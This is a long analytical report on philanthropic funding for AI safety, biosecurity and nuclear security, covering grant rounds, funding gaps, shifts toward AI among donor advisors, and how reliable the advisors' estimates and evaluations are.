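The best recent evidence of unfunded small projects comes from the platform grantmaking.ai. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* announced grants of $5,000 to $50,000 per project, with decisions due by 28 July. The three reviewers were Gavin Leech, co-founder of the research group Arb; Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS; and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader who had personally given away over $1.5 million.

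The organisers screened out 143 of the 581 applications, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33, or 5.7%, got money. That rate alone is weak evidence on whether AI safety is short of money, because the organisers had fixed the $1 million budget in advance. Open calls often have low success rates, as the nuclear consortium's did. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog's general grants programme funded 42 of 654 applications, or 6.4%. The programme rejected some good ideas for lack of money, and others because it couldn't evaluate them in enough depth or had conflicts of interest.

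The 58 or more endorsed projects that got nothing are better evidence. Funding 58 of them would have cost only $2.9 million, even if each had received the round's maximum grant of $50,000 rather than the average used in the earlier estimate of $1.8 million. The true gap could be smaller, because the standard for endorsement may be lower than the standard for funding, or larger, because some projects may have needed more than $50,000.

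Either way, the sum is small for a field that expects to receive more than a billion dollars. Coefficient could have funded every endorsed project with less than 0.3% of its expected commitments for the year. The projects probably went unfunded because no funder with spare money had looked at them, or because those who had were less impressed than the reviewers.

Before the results came out, one commenter on the *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* announcement took the opposite view, that funding was plentiful and great applicants were scarce. That view is still consistent with the results if many of the 91 were good but not great.

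The Falcon Fund, another small programme, offers some support for that reply. Abramovitch runs it on Manifund, and it mostly makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000. It opened in April 2026, and by late September, according to Manifund, it had given away $140,000 in five grants and had $500,000 on offer. It would probably have spent faster if it had many excellent applicants, though it may also have been slow because one person runs it in their spare time.

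### Rounds that grew beyond their estimates

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million in its 2026 main round, but the final figure was $63.64 million, more than twice the upper estimate. Its evaluators evidently found many more applications worth supporting than the fund had planned for, and its funders were willing to pay for them.

But the fund's estimates are a poor baseline. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives estimates for three tracks that total $10 million to $20 million, but the recommendations came to about $34 million, so the fund had already exceeded its upper estimate by about 70% the year before. Cautious forecasting probably explains some of the excess in 2026, and Moskovitz's arrival may explain much of the rest.

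Lightcone Commons, a newer scheme with a similar process and some of the same funders, followed the same pattern. It expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round and now expects to distribute about $45 million. By November it had not published a list of grants, so outsiders could not judge their quality.

These rounds suggest that AI safety is neither severely short of money nor almost without organisations that can use it, since funders expanded their budgets easily and evaluators found so much to recommend. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations averaged about $550,000 each, far more than a grant from grantmaking.ai but small for Coefficient.

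The round also allows a rough check on the earlier comment that named five organisations able to absorb an extra $10 million. Four of them are on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list: Apollo Research, METR, Palisade Research and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Together they received $3.7 million, or $5.2 million including a sum listed separately for METR. If the commenter meant $10 million each, the round covered at most 13% of what those four could use. The evaluators may have thought the organisations needed less, or expected Coefficient to pay for the rest.

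### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving launched a call for founders in September 2026. It is also employing talent scouts and offering a bounty to people who refer successful founders. Coefficient's *Project Tailwind* calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress". It compares AI with aviation, which has accident investigators and bodies that certify aircraft, and with finance, which has independent auditors, and says AI had nothing like these until recently.

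The available grants come in three sizes, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*:

- **Pre-seed:** $200,000 to $2 million, usually for 9 to 18 months of developing an idea and building a team.
- **Seed:** $2 million to $20 million, to launch and expand an organisation over 18 to 36 months.
- **Scale:** $20 million to more than $200 million, for world-class founding teams or organisations with a strong record.

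Individuals can apply for the first kind before they have set up a legal entity. If their idea goes well, they can ask for more after three months.

Tailwind is strong evidence that Coefficient has more money for ambitious projects than teams to run them, because a funder short of money would not pay people to find new applicants for grants of this size. Coefficient has not published any results from the call, so it can't yet show how rare good founders are. People may have been waiting for an invitation like this one.

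Coefficient Giving says limited staff time is the main thing preventing it from increasing its impact. It does not expect to answer every submission and may stop accepting them if too many arrive. Muehlhauser wrote in May that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually left that money unspent for another year. He was writing in a job advert, but Coefficient had extended the deadline because too few people had applied.

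Looking for founders makes the shortage of staff worse. Muehlhauser said that creating a new organisation takes far more staff time per dollar than answering an application or renewing a grant. His part of Coefficient had closed a request for proposals so that it could do more of this work. Some existing projects may have lost a chance of funding as a result.

EA Funds also thinks that a funder that starts with a list of organisations it wants can miss ideas that its own staff haven't thought of. Tailwind accepts ideas that are not on its list, but only for projects that address catastrophic risks from AI, and a first grant is usually at least $200,000.

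### Two shortages at different grant sizes

A grantmaker who has to give away $30 million a year could make 15 grants of $2 million, or 1,000 grants of $30,000, which is about four every working day. Coefficient's public lists suggest that it has responded by making larger grants. Excluding the $160 million for Resolution, its average grant rose from about $1.8 million in 2025 to $3.3 million in 2026.

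A funder with too few staff can reasonably turn down a small grant that would do more good per dollar than a large one. Let *s* be the size of a grant, *v* the good it does per dollar (where the funder's marginal grant scores 1), and *h* the hours needed to investigate it. The gain from each hour of work is:

*s* × (*v* − 1) ÷ *h*

Suppose a $30,000 project is ten times as good per dollar as the marginal grant and takes 20 hours to investigate. The gain over the marginal grant is $30,000 × 9 ÷ 20, or $13,500 per hour of investigation. For a $3 million project that is only 1.5 times as good as the marginal grant and takes 100 hours, the gain is $15,000 per hour. The funder should choose the larger project, even though each dollar does less than a sixth as much good.

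These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a funder with a billion dollars can leave excellent small projects unfunded. The small project needs a funder that can assess it in fewer hours, so giving the large funder more money would not help. If the assessment took five hours, the gain would rise to $54,000 an hour. BlueDot already works roughly this way, with a 15-minute application for grants of up to $20,000 and an average decision time of five days.

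The evidence points to a different limit at each size:

| Size of grant | Some of the funders | What seems scarcest |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | BlueDot, grantmaking.ai | Time to review applications, and sometimes money |
| $50,000 to $200,000 | Transformative AI Fund, Falcon Fund | Unclear, because the funds have published little |
| $200,000 to $20 million | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Project Tailwind | Founders, and staff to assess them |
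| Over $20 million | Project Tailwind | Organisations that can use the money well |

Money cannot easily move between the rows. A student who needs $30,000 to test an idea could not use the $20 million that a team needs to build an auditing organisation. Some of today's small projects may grow into large organisations, as EA Funds hopes, but most won't.

The table also suggests that the best use of a donation depends on its size. Someone with $50,000 could fund one or two projects that grantmaking.ai's reviewers endorsed, after checking that the projects still need the money. A donor with $50 million would struggle to spend it that way. They might do more by hiring grantmakers or backing a strong founder, though they would then be competing with Coefficient for the same few people.

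## How did the advisors' recommendations shift after 2022?

Most of the new money in these fields is going to AI, but the advisors had begun shifting toward AI before that money arrived. In 2023, Longview Philanthropy's public fund still gave 41% of its money to projects solely on biosecurity or nuclear weapons. By 2025, all of its grants involved AI. Founders Pledge made a similar shift, and in August 2026 EA Funds replaced a fund for all catastrophic risks with one for AI. Biosecurity lost the most support. Longview kept a separate nuclear security team, and the field gained a joint funding scheme.

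| Grants | Total | AI, alone or with another field | Biosecurity alone | Nuclear alone | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Pledge, advised grants, September 2023 to January 2024 | $5.7 million | 0% | 53% | 47% | 0% |
| Founders Pledge fund, 2025 | $1.68 million | 59% | 0% | 41% | 0% |
| Founders Pledge, published grants, January to October 2026 | $1.41 million | 89% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Emerging Challenges Fund, 2023 | $0.73 million | 59% | 31% | 10% | 0% |
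| Emerging Challenges Fund, 2024 | $1.29 million | 68% | 0% | 20% | 12% |
| Emerging Challenges Fund, 2025 | About $1.5 million | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 round | $34.2 million | 86% | 7% | Under 1% | 6% |

The shares for Founders Pledge and the Emerging Challenges Fund are approximate because they come from sorting each grant by its published description. The totals are also small enough that one large grant can change a year's percentages.

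### Founders Pledge: from great-power conflict to AI tests

Founders Pledge built its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund around great-power conflict because it had recently researched the subject. In the launch post, it called international security "a current specialty" and expected the fund to cover more areas as it gained staff. It discussed AI mainly as a military technology. For example, it suggested an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, which might reduce military rivalries and provide a basis for later AI governance.

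The fund's managers also advised outside donors on three large grants in 2023 and early 2024, two for nuclear work and one for biosecurity. Together, these grants came to three times the roughly $1.9 million that the fund itself had paid out by the end of 2024.

The turn towards AI began in December 2024. A month earlier, a report to the US Congress had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. According to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*, the fund's managers responded by developing a project with the Carnegie Endowment on AI competition between the United States and China. The fund and a group of donors gave the project $300,000. Less than a year before, on Founders Pledge's advice, the Endowment had received $2.5 million for nuclear work. Both projects included unofficial talks between rival powers.

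Founders Pledge did the same with several grants in 2025. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control much of the manufacturing behind advanced AI chips, but Founders Pledge found that they had no standing forum for discussing the risks with the US, so it paid for one. It also paid to add AI to a course for arms control negotiators, most of whom it thought knew little about recent AI progress. Even the $400,000 project on ending a nuclear war, which the table lists as purely nuclear, covers the possible effects of AI agents and AI-assisted negotiation.

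The grants of early 2026 were a bigger change, because they paid for technical tests of AI models instead of talks between experts. The staff had also changed, with Ruhl, who wrote the nuclear and biosecurity guides, having moved to Coefficient Giving. By November 2026, Founders Pledge listed three people on its catastrophic risks programme: Matt Lerner, a social scientist who leads it; Sammy Martin, who has a master's degree in AI and previously worked on forecasting AI catastrophes; and a research assistant. Martin wrote the post that explained the AI grants.

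This team still funds work on nuclear risk. In October 2026 it made three grants totalling $250,000 for work on how AI or events in space could lead to nuclear use. Founders Pledge gave $70,000 of that to study whether an independent centre could pool data on satellites, so that governments would be less likely to mistake an accident in orbit for an attack on their nuclear command systems.

### Longview: more AI staff and no biosecurity team

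Longview started its nuclear programme in December 2021, slightly before this period, because it judged that the field had room for more funding. According to *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy*, MacArthur's exit would probably leave many exceptional people in need of support, and it would also be a good time to refocus the field on its most important goals. The programme lost its expected budget when FTX collapsed, but Longview kept it going.

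The AI side has since grown faster. In November 2025 Longview Philanthropy said it would enter 2026 with six AI grantmakers and four nuclear ones. A year later, it listed ten people in its AI programme and still four in its nuclear programme. The two counts may not be directly comparable, since the ten include a chief of staff. The difference in funding is larger. Longview's private Frontier AI Fund, which opened in December 2024, paid out about three times as much in nine months as the Emerging Challenges Fund did in four years.

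Longview also broadened its AI work. It set up a private fund for digital sentience, which concerns whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, and supported research on building controls into AI hardware. One commenter on its 2025 appeal endorsed Longview's Frontier AI Fund but expected the digital sentience fund to pay for unfocused efforts to recruit researchers. The fund's manager replied that broad research and recruitment were among the best ways to improve the long-term future of AI systems.

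In April 2026, Longview Philanthropy still described biosecurity as one of its three grantmaking areas. By November, it said its grantmaking consisted of its AI and nuclear programmes, although it still named biological threats among the risks it wanted to reduce. Longview's April and November pages don't explain the change, so donors cannot tell whether Longview thinks biosecurity has enough money or whether it has nobody to work on it.

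### The Emerging Challenges Fund, 2022 to 2026

Giving What We Can created the Longtermism Fund, which opened in August 2022, and asked Longview to choose the grants. Townsend explains that it was for donors who wanted to support larger and more easily understood projects than those of the Long-Term Future Fund. Longview took full control in November 2023 and renamed the fund. Giving What We Can had begun to evaluate it and wanted to reduce the conflict of interest from having created it.

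In 2023 the fund made eight grants, including three for biosecurity worth $230,000. The biosecurity grants went to Blueprint Biosecurity, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's work on the Biological Weapons Convention, and a centre that studies communicable diseases. Only one of the 2024 grants listed by Longview Philanthropy has biosecurity in its description, a $150,000 grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which also advises on AI. All six grants in 2025 concerned AI, though some overlapped with the other fields. Their subjects included talks between the US and China on AI and arms control, and whether AI could speed up biological misuse.

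These figures probably overstate Longview's move away from nuclear work. By 2024 it also had a public Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund that could support good nuclear projects, while biosecurity projects had no such alternative at Longview.

In 2026 Longview Philanthropy announced that it would close the Emerging Challenges Fund, and that the final round would include only donations received by 30 September. Longview preferred to concentrate on advising major donors, and the size of the fund's donations supports that choice. In 2025 the fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, an average of about $690 each. One person giving the $100,000 minimum for Longview's private funds contributes as much as 145 average donors.

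This was a decision about Longview's own role. Donations were still coming in, at $1.5 million in a year, and Longview did not say that good projects had become scarce. A donor who supported the fund because of gaps in biosecurity or nuclear security has no reason to think those gaps have closed.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund could support work on any risk to humanity's long-term future, but most of its money was already going to AI, though the exact share is unknown. In 2023 one of its managers, answering a question about *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, did not have a good breakdown by cause. In August 2025 FJehn found no grants for catastrophic risks other than AI and biosecurity among the fund's recent grants. FJehn had applied for funding for such work and knew several others who had too. The 2026 change of scope therefore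 mostly made official what the fund had been doing for years.

Two separate decisions produced that change. The old managers decided to stop, and EA Funds decided what should come next.

Writing for the Long-Term Future Fund, Parikh explained that the managers left because they had other valuable work to do, such as Oliver Habryka's new funding platform, Lightcone Commons. The fund had relied on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations, because Parikh thought full-time grantmakers found it harder to recognise promising ideas that others had overlooked. Some of the grants Parikh found most exciting also created legal risks for the charity that housed the fund, and Parikh doubted that AI safety most needed more hours spent evaluating applications. These reasons had little to do with the relative needs of the three fields.

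One of Parikh's points does concern room for more funding. When the fund began in 2017, few others made grants in AI safety, but several now run large programmes for the same kinds of applicants. On its own, this is a reason not to start another AI fund. But EA Funds says early-stage AI projects need many more funders.

EA Funds gave its new Transformative AI Fund a full-time team and a narrower scope for biosecurity and nuclear projects, which the fund considers only if they involve AI. This excludes, for example, designing respirators for an extreme pandemic. The scope is also wider in that EA Funds welcomes a small number of projects on digital sentience, such as research on whether AI systems can suffer, and on making the future go well after advanced AI arrives, even if they don't reduce the risk of a catastrophe. EA Funds says developments in the field and discussions on the EA Forum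 influenced its decision to include these projects.

The old fund's remaining money is also shifting toward AI. The managers decided to distribute about three-quarters of it themselves, mostly through Lightcone Commons, where they expected most of it to fund work on shaping advanced AI. The rest became the new fund's starting money. Some of the money came from people who had given to a fund for every kind of catastrophic risk, though the managers believe these decisions respect those donors' preferences.

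### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a useful comparison because it invites applications from many fields and publishes its recommendations. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigned one or two subjects to each of the 89 organisations in the fund's 2025 round, which Jaan Tallinn funded. It estimated the minimum funding for each subject by counting only grants to organisations that clearly specialised in it, and the maximum by counting the whole grant of every organisation that did some work on it.

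By this method, AI received between $28.2 million and $30.6 million, and biosecurity between $2.3 million and $2.9 million. Catastrophic risks other than AI and biosecurity received at most $292,000. Earlier rounds seemed to give nuclear war and general disaster resilience a larger share, but the analysis does not test this impression in the same detail.

Biosecurity's share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations rose between 2024 and 2025, but the whole increase depends on two closely connected organisations. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists about $460,000 for three clearly biological organisations, SecureBio, SecureDNA and Blueprint Biosecurity, which was 2.4% of the $19 million round. In 2025, according to the fund, SecureBio and SecureDNA alone received $2.25 million, or 6.6% of the round.

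Work on other risks received less funding. ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after disasters such as a nuclear winter, received $113,000 in 2024 and $30,000 in 2025. Neither list includes any organisation that works mainly on nuclear weapons.

Tallinn's own aims explain much of the round's 86% for AI, though the figure also reflects the evaluators' opinions of the projects. Manifund summarises his aims as restricting AI, through measures such as liability laws and off-switches, and setting examples of its positive use. In 2026 the fund added three themed rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

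### A joint return to nuclear funding

Against this trend, Founders Pledge and Longview helped found the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers in 2025. Founders Pledge reasoned that most promising nuclear projects need more money than a single funder can provide. Longview wanted to revive nuclear philanthropy. It also held a summit that year for other funders and signatories of the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. The Global Challenges Foundation has since joined the consortium.

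The consortium funds research on nuclear risks other than those from AI. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York, Longview contributed to a $491,000 project at the University of Wisconsin–Madison that models the effects of nuclear war, and to a $473,500 project that uses open sources to estimate China's nuclear programme. Longview does take a particular interest in AI through its separate nuclear fund, and names the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons as a focus of its research on new military technology.

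This return reflects a judgement that nuclear work lacks money. That judgement is fairly credible, since the largest funder had left the field and Coefficient Giving had chosen not to replace it. But the return is small. The consortium's members together awarded $5.4 million in the first round, about half of what Longview's Frontier AI Fund paid out in nine months. Founders Pledge contributed more to the organising than to the grants.

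### Did the risks change?

Founders Pledge gives this explanation most directly, saying in its post on the 2026 grants that it directed money to AI because the risks were "no longer hypothetical". Its main example was Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, which could break into computer networks without human help.

AI has become more dangerous since 2022, but the advisors think other risks have grown too. Longview says the risk of nuclear weapons being used has increased since Russia invaded Ukraine. Founders Pledge describes the nuclear situation as more complicated now that arms control agreements are lapsing, and expects AI to make biological threats worse. Greater danger could therefore justify more spending on all three fields, but it does not explain why Longview stopped prioritizing biosecurity.

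A higher risk also does not guarantee that the next dollar will do more good. In the formula used earlier, *D* × *P* × *T* ÷ *S*, the value of a dollar rises with the probability of a catastrophe, *P*, and falls with current spending, *S*. Suppose that spending on preventing an AI catastrophe tripled in a year, roughly the growth that AI safety funders expect in their giving in 2026, while the probability of the catastrophe doubled. If the other factors stayed the same, the next dollar would do two-thirds as much good as before. An advisor who moves towards AI at such a time needs another reason, such as valuable work that the new money does not fund.

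### Did the best unfunded work change?

Founders Pledge's 2026 grants for better tests of AI models would have been less useful in 2023, when no regulator had the power to enforce safety rules on the most advanced models. By mid-2026 the EU was about to gain that power. In June President Trump had also ordered the US government to test new models for hacking abilities before release, with developers giving agencies up to 30 days of early access. Governments could therefore act on the results of better tests. Similarly, the European groups that the Emerging Challenges Fund supported in 2024 could help draft the EU's code of practice only once the AI Act had passed.

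Some of the shift may also have started with the grantees. According to the analysis of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, many organisations the fund had supported before had recently moved mainly into AI. A fund that kept supporting the same organisations would give a rising share of its grants to AI, even if its managers had never decided to favour the field.

A good argument of the same type supports leaving biosecurity. Coefficient Giving's grants there grew at least fivefold between 2024 and 2026, so a small fund's money became less likely to determine whether projects Coefficient likes get funded. But neither Longview nor EA Funds uses this argument. EA Funds says only that it sees fewer opportunities and has limited expertise. Founders Pledge draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Coefficient's size. It wants more donors in biosecurity so that the field depends less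 on one funder, though its own fund made no grants in 2025 for biosecurity work unrelated to AI.

### Staff and donors

Staff changes explain some of the shifts better than others. Founders Pledge began funding AI dialogues while Ruhl, a specialist in nuclear and biological risks, still managed the fund, so the new team cannot have caused that shift, though it could well have influenced the later choice of technical tests. EA Funds says its lack of biosecurity and nuclear expertise is one reason for its narrower scope. That scope may last, because the fund has been recruiting people with knowledge of AI, and people tend to find good projects in the fields they know.

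Donors had less direct influence on the Emerging Challenges Fund. They had no say in how it divided their money among the three risks, so the move to AI was Longview's choice. The fund's rules may have contributed to the move, because they favoured projects that were easy to explain and benefited from having many supporters, and European AI groups fitted both conditions well.

Donors had much more influence in nuclear security. Longview's programme stayed small after FTX collapsed because it lacked donors, so its size is not evidence that Longview had lost interest in nuclear risk.

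Future donors may push the advisors further towards AI, especially if employees of AI companies give the billions that Parikh expects. But Founders Pledge's fund still covered nuclear, biological and AI risks in 2025, and it raised $8.25 million that year, compared with about $2.7 million in all earlier years combined. Some donors will evidently support such a fund, even as other organisations decide not to run one.

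## How reliable are the advisors' estimates?

Donors can rarely check what an advisor tells them about a funding gap, because the applications, grant files and other funders' plans are mostly private. In 2023 Giving What We Can evaluated Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund and EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund on donors' behalf. It learned a good deal about how the funds chose grants, but much less about what the grants achieved. The few published checks of results are small, and none measures how many projects would have found money anyway.

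### What Giving What We Can saw in 2023

Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* estimates the time spent on each organisation at about 10 researcher-days, including planning and internal discussion.

For several of the Emerging Challenges Fund's grants, Townsend could read almost all of Longview's internal reasoning. For the others, Townsend saw only what Longview had sent to donors, which usually omitted some considerations. Townsend also had partial or full access to six of Longview's other grants and investigations. Across all this material, Townsend saw only one project that Longview had considered thoroughly and then not funded. The evaluation could therefore provide little evidence of how good the rejected projects were, and a donor would need that evidence to judge Longview's room for more funding.

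Giving What We Can declared a conflict of interest because it had created the fund, written the launch material and the public reports on grants, and belonged to the same legal entity as Longview, Effective Ventures. Townsend found that the public reports had left out the case against each grant, although Longview's internal documents nearly always included one. Donors therefore read a more favorable account than Longview's staff did. Townsend mostly blamed Giving What We Can for the omission.

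Townsend concentrated on process because the fund was new and many of its grants would have happened without it. The one useful check on results was of forecasts Longview had made about an organisation it supported several years earlier. Public information showed that the organisation had met or exceeded them. This shows that Longview can recognise a good project, but because several funders had wanted to support the organisation, it doesn't show that Longview's money made the difference. Longview normally checks its forecasts only when it considers renewing a grant.

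Giving What We Can was more critical of the Long-Term Future Fund. It thought the fund had strong applicants and a good basic process, but kept poor records of its reasoning and took too long to respond. It attributed both problems to a shortage of grantmaking capacity as applications grew. A lack of staff time later seems to have limited the fund more than a lack of money did, which supports that diagnosis.

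Giving What We Can found no justifiable reason to prefer either fund for an extra dollar, so it split its Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them. The equal split reflects a lack of evidence, not a finding that the two funds were equally good. When Giving What We Can had more evidence, it did choose between funds. In animal welfare, for example, it recommended EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund over Animal Charity Evaluators' grants programme, which did slightly worse on several indicators.

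A recommendation also means less than many donors might assume. In a 2023 question-and-answer session, Giving What We Can's researchers said an evaluator could qualify as the best available option even if its work hadn't particularly impressed them. They had examined two funds for catastrophic risks and knew of nothing clearly better. Giving What We Can also takes no view on how impact varies between its three broad areas, and it treats nuclear security, biosecurity and AI safety as parts of one area, so donors can't use its ratings to work out which of those fields is shortest of money.

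### What high fungibility means for a donor

Longview openly acknowledged that another funder would often have paid for the Emerging Challenges Fund's projects. In those cases, a gift to the fund can still have value because it frees the other funder's money for other uses. Under the formula given earlier, the gift's value depends on *p*, the chance that someone else would have paid, and *r*, the relative value of what that funder does with the money it saves.

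If *p* is 80%, a $1,000 gift is worth $920 when *r* is 0.9, but only $440 when *r* is 0.3. Most of the result depends on the other funder's next grant, which the donor will never hear about. In practice, a donor to the fund was largely supporting whatever Longview's wealthy clients, or Coefficient Giving, funded next.

Townsend understood this and so looked at Longview's wider grantmaking. Townsend also tried to establish how well Longview coordinated with other funders, and found many indirect signs of coordination, such as references to grants whose sizes two funders had agreed on, but had not checked any detailed example. The conclusion that high fungibility was acceptable therefore depends on the part of the evaluation with the weakest evidence.

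Because money is fungible, a donation to one cause can also increase funding for another. If a donor gives to nuclear security because it has lost its largest funder, that gift may free a Longview client's money for AI safety. This is fine for donors who trust Longview to choose between causes, but not for those with a firm view of which cause to fund.

### A recommendation with no fund behind it

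In 2025 Giving What We Can (GWWC) evaluated no funds for catastrophic risks. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) listed new evaluations of the same two funds among GWWC's next priorities, but both funds announced their closure before GWWC could do them. Of the eight candidates GWWC approached for evaluation in 2026, only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready. EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation of its Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, when there should be some grants to examine. Other candidates had not confirmed.

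As a result, Giving What We Can no longer recommends any other organisation's fund for reducing catastrophic risks. It lists the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, the Transformative AI Fund and Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund as promising on its donation platform, but has not evaluated them. It says its favourable verdict on the Long-Term Future Fund does not apply to that fund's successor, which has different managers and a different remit. Giving What We Can considers it a good sign that the old managers handed over about $1 million that they could have distributed as grants. The sign is a mild one, because they kept about three-quarters of the balance to distribute in other ways.

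Giving What We Can still recommends its own Risks and Resilience Fund, which it calls the best public option for donors who want their giving to follow the latest research. What happens to a donation depends on when it arrived:

- **Before October 2026:** it goes to the final grant rounds of the two closing funds.
- **From October 2026:** some of it will probably go to the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund if that fund passes its evaluation. The rest waits for the evaluations planned for early 2027.

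If no fund passes in 2027, Giving What We Can's researchers expect to choose projects themselves with advice from experts. Someone who gave to the fund in November 2026 therefore did so before the researchers knew where most of the money would go. Waiting a few months for better information is reasonable, but a donor who already trusts one of the three listed funds gains little by waiting.

### Raising money for the gap you describe

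Most organizations that estimate funding gaps also ask for money to fill them. This gives them a reason to choose the more alarming of two defensible figures, and sometimes they do. Longview Philanthropy says in the text it supplied for its nuclear fund's donation page that the exit of the MacArthur Foundation, the largest funder, cut nuclear security funding in half. Founders Pledge puts the loss at 32%, and MacArthur's average giving supports the lower figure.

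In the post announcing its biosecurity guide, Founders Pledge asked readers to donate to its own fund, which it described as top-rated by Giving What We Can. Until late 2023, Giving What We Can recommended funds because it trusted the organisations that ran them, and it has still not evaluated this one. A donor could easily have thought the rating was based on an independent evaluation.

A good reply to this criticism is that a fund reading the applications knows more about its own funding gap than anyone else, and an advisor who finds a real gap should raise money for it. The managers also don't take a share of the donations. Founders Pledge covers its fund's running costs from other sources, and Longview advises its clients for free.

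Some of the funds have also acted against their apparent interest. The Long-Term Future Fund told donors in September 2023 that it was no longer very short of money, only weeks after a public appeal. Longview closed a fund that was still attracting $1.5 million a year. These decisions suggest that the organisations don't simply try to raise as much as possible, although their staff's jobs and reputations still depend on donors believing in the work.

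An estimate of a funding gap is more credible if the method behind it could have produced a small one. The Long-Term Future Fund scored its applications and added up their costs, so a weak batch would have led to a small gap. Longview Philanthropy reports $68 million in "promising" nuclear proposals but has published no scores for them, and the figure appears on a page that invites readers to support its fund, so it deserves less weight.

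### The same people and the same money

Several estimates that seem to confirm one another share contributors. A Longview grantmaker reviewed Founders Pledge's nuclear guide, and a Coefficient Giving officer reviewed its biosecurity guide. On Founders Pledge's advice, the Patient Philanthropy Fund paid for Toma's study of MacArthur's exit. In the evaluation of the Emerging Challenges Fund, Townsend thanks three outside reviewers, two of whom worked for Founders Pledge, whose own fund was a candidate for the next evaluation.

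Ruhl's move from Founders Pledge to Coefficient Giving in June 2025 also links the two organizations. Founders Pledge lists Ruhl as co-leading its fund in 2025 and for part of 2026, but Coefficient's staff profile describes that role as a past one. The two accounts don't quite agree, but Ruhl seems to have worked for both organizations for some months.

The advisors' funding also overlaps. Coefficient Giving recommended two grants totalling just over $5 million to EA Funds, partly so that the Long-Term Future Fund and another EA Funds programme could pass money on to projects. Since 2025, Founders Pledge and Longview have drawn on the same pool of applications for nuclear grants through their consortium.

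A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose two advisors estimate the same gap, and each has a typical error of *s*. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they work independently and 1 if they always make the same mistake. The typical error of their average is:

*s* × √[(1 + *ρ*) ÷ 2]

If two advisors' errors are independent, averaging their estimates reduces the typical error by 29%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it by only 5%. Nobody has measured this correlation for these advisors, but when two of them interview the same experts and use the same grant index, a donor should treat their agreement as only slightly stronger evidence than one advisor's estimate.

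In such small fields, a reviewer with no ties to any funder would often know too little to find the mistakes. Founders Pledge also printed the two outside reviews in the biosecurity guide, so readers can see who the reviewers were and what they thought. And sharing people has not always produced agreement. Toma's estimate of the nuclear shortfall was lower than Founders Pledge's earlier one, though a higher number would have been more likely to please the advisor behind the grant.

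### Shortages and unspent balances

In 2025, Founders Pledge's fund received $8.25 million and granted $1.68 million, and it held $7.46 million at the end of the year. Donors gave more than twice as much that year as the fund had granted in its entire existence ($3.57 million). Founders Pledge appealed for continued support in the same report that gave these figures.

Founders Pledge attributed the December figure to strong donations late in 2025 and said it would spend the vast majority of the balance in the coming quarters. The explanation is fair, because money that arrives in November can't pay for a grant made the previous March.

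It is a weaker explanation for what followed. The five AI grants in the first half of 2026 came to about $1.16 million, but according to Founders Pledge, members of its community gave $200,000 of that separately. Even if the fund paid for all three grants announced in October, published grants had used only about $1.2 million by then, or 16% of the December balance. At that pace the balance would last about five years. The true share could be higher, because the fund may have made unannounced grants or committed money to the nuclear consortium's second round.

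Founders Pledge's balance suggests that the work of finding and investigating grants limited how much this fund could spend. If so, another donation would do little to relieve a shortage of money in the field until the fund's staff could spend faster. The balance doesn't show that nuclear or AI projects are well funded, because they can be short of money even when the fund has plenty.

A fund in effect spends a new donation only after it has spent the money it already holds. Suppose that takes four years, and each year of delay reduces a grant's value by 10%. A dollar given today would then do about 66 cents' worth of good, ignoring interest. If the fund clears its balance within a year, the loss is at most 10 cents.

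Founders Pledge also argues that it needs cash on hand because crises come without warning. That justifies a reserve, but Founders Pledge doesn't name a target size, and without one a donor can't tell a deliberate reserve from a backlog. To its credit, it did publish its balance. Prospective donors could reasonably ask other funds for the same figure and for the amount already promised to grantees.

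### How past grants turned out

The closest thing to an independent check on a fund's results is *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), which covers 23 early grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. At least two years after each grant, Sempere searched online for what the grantee had produced and judged whether the project had gone as well as expected.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
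|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 17 grants that Sempere could judge, 11 met or exceeded expectations. The share among all 23 could be from 48% to 74%, depending on how the other six turned out. Those six received more than a third of the money. Sempere at first suspected that they had failed, but after following up on some grants found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

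That is a respectable record for risky grants, but the sample is tiny. It covers about 2% of the money the fund gave away in its lifetime, all from a period when AI safety and the fund were very different from today. Sempere also left out five grants because of conflicts of interest.

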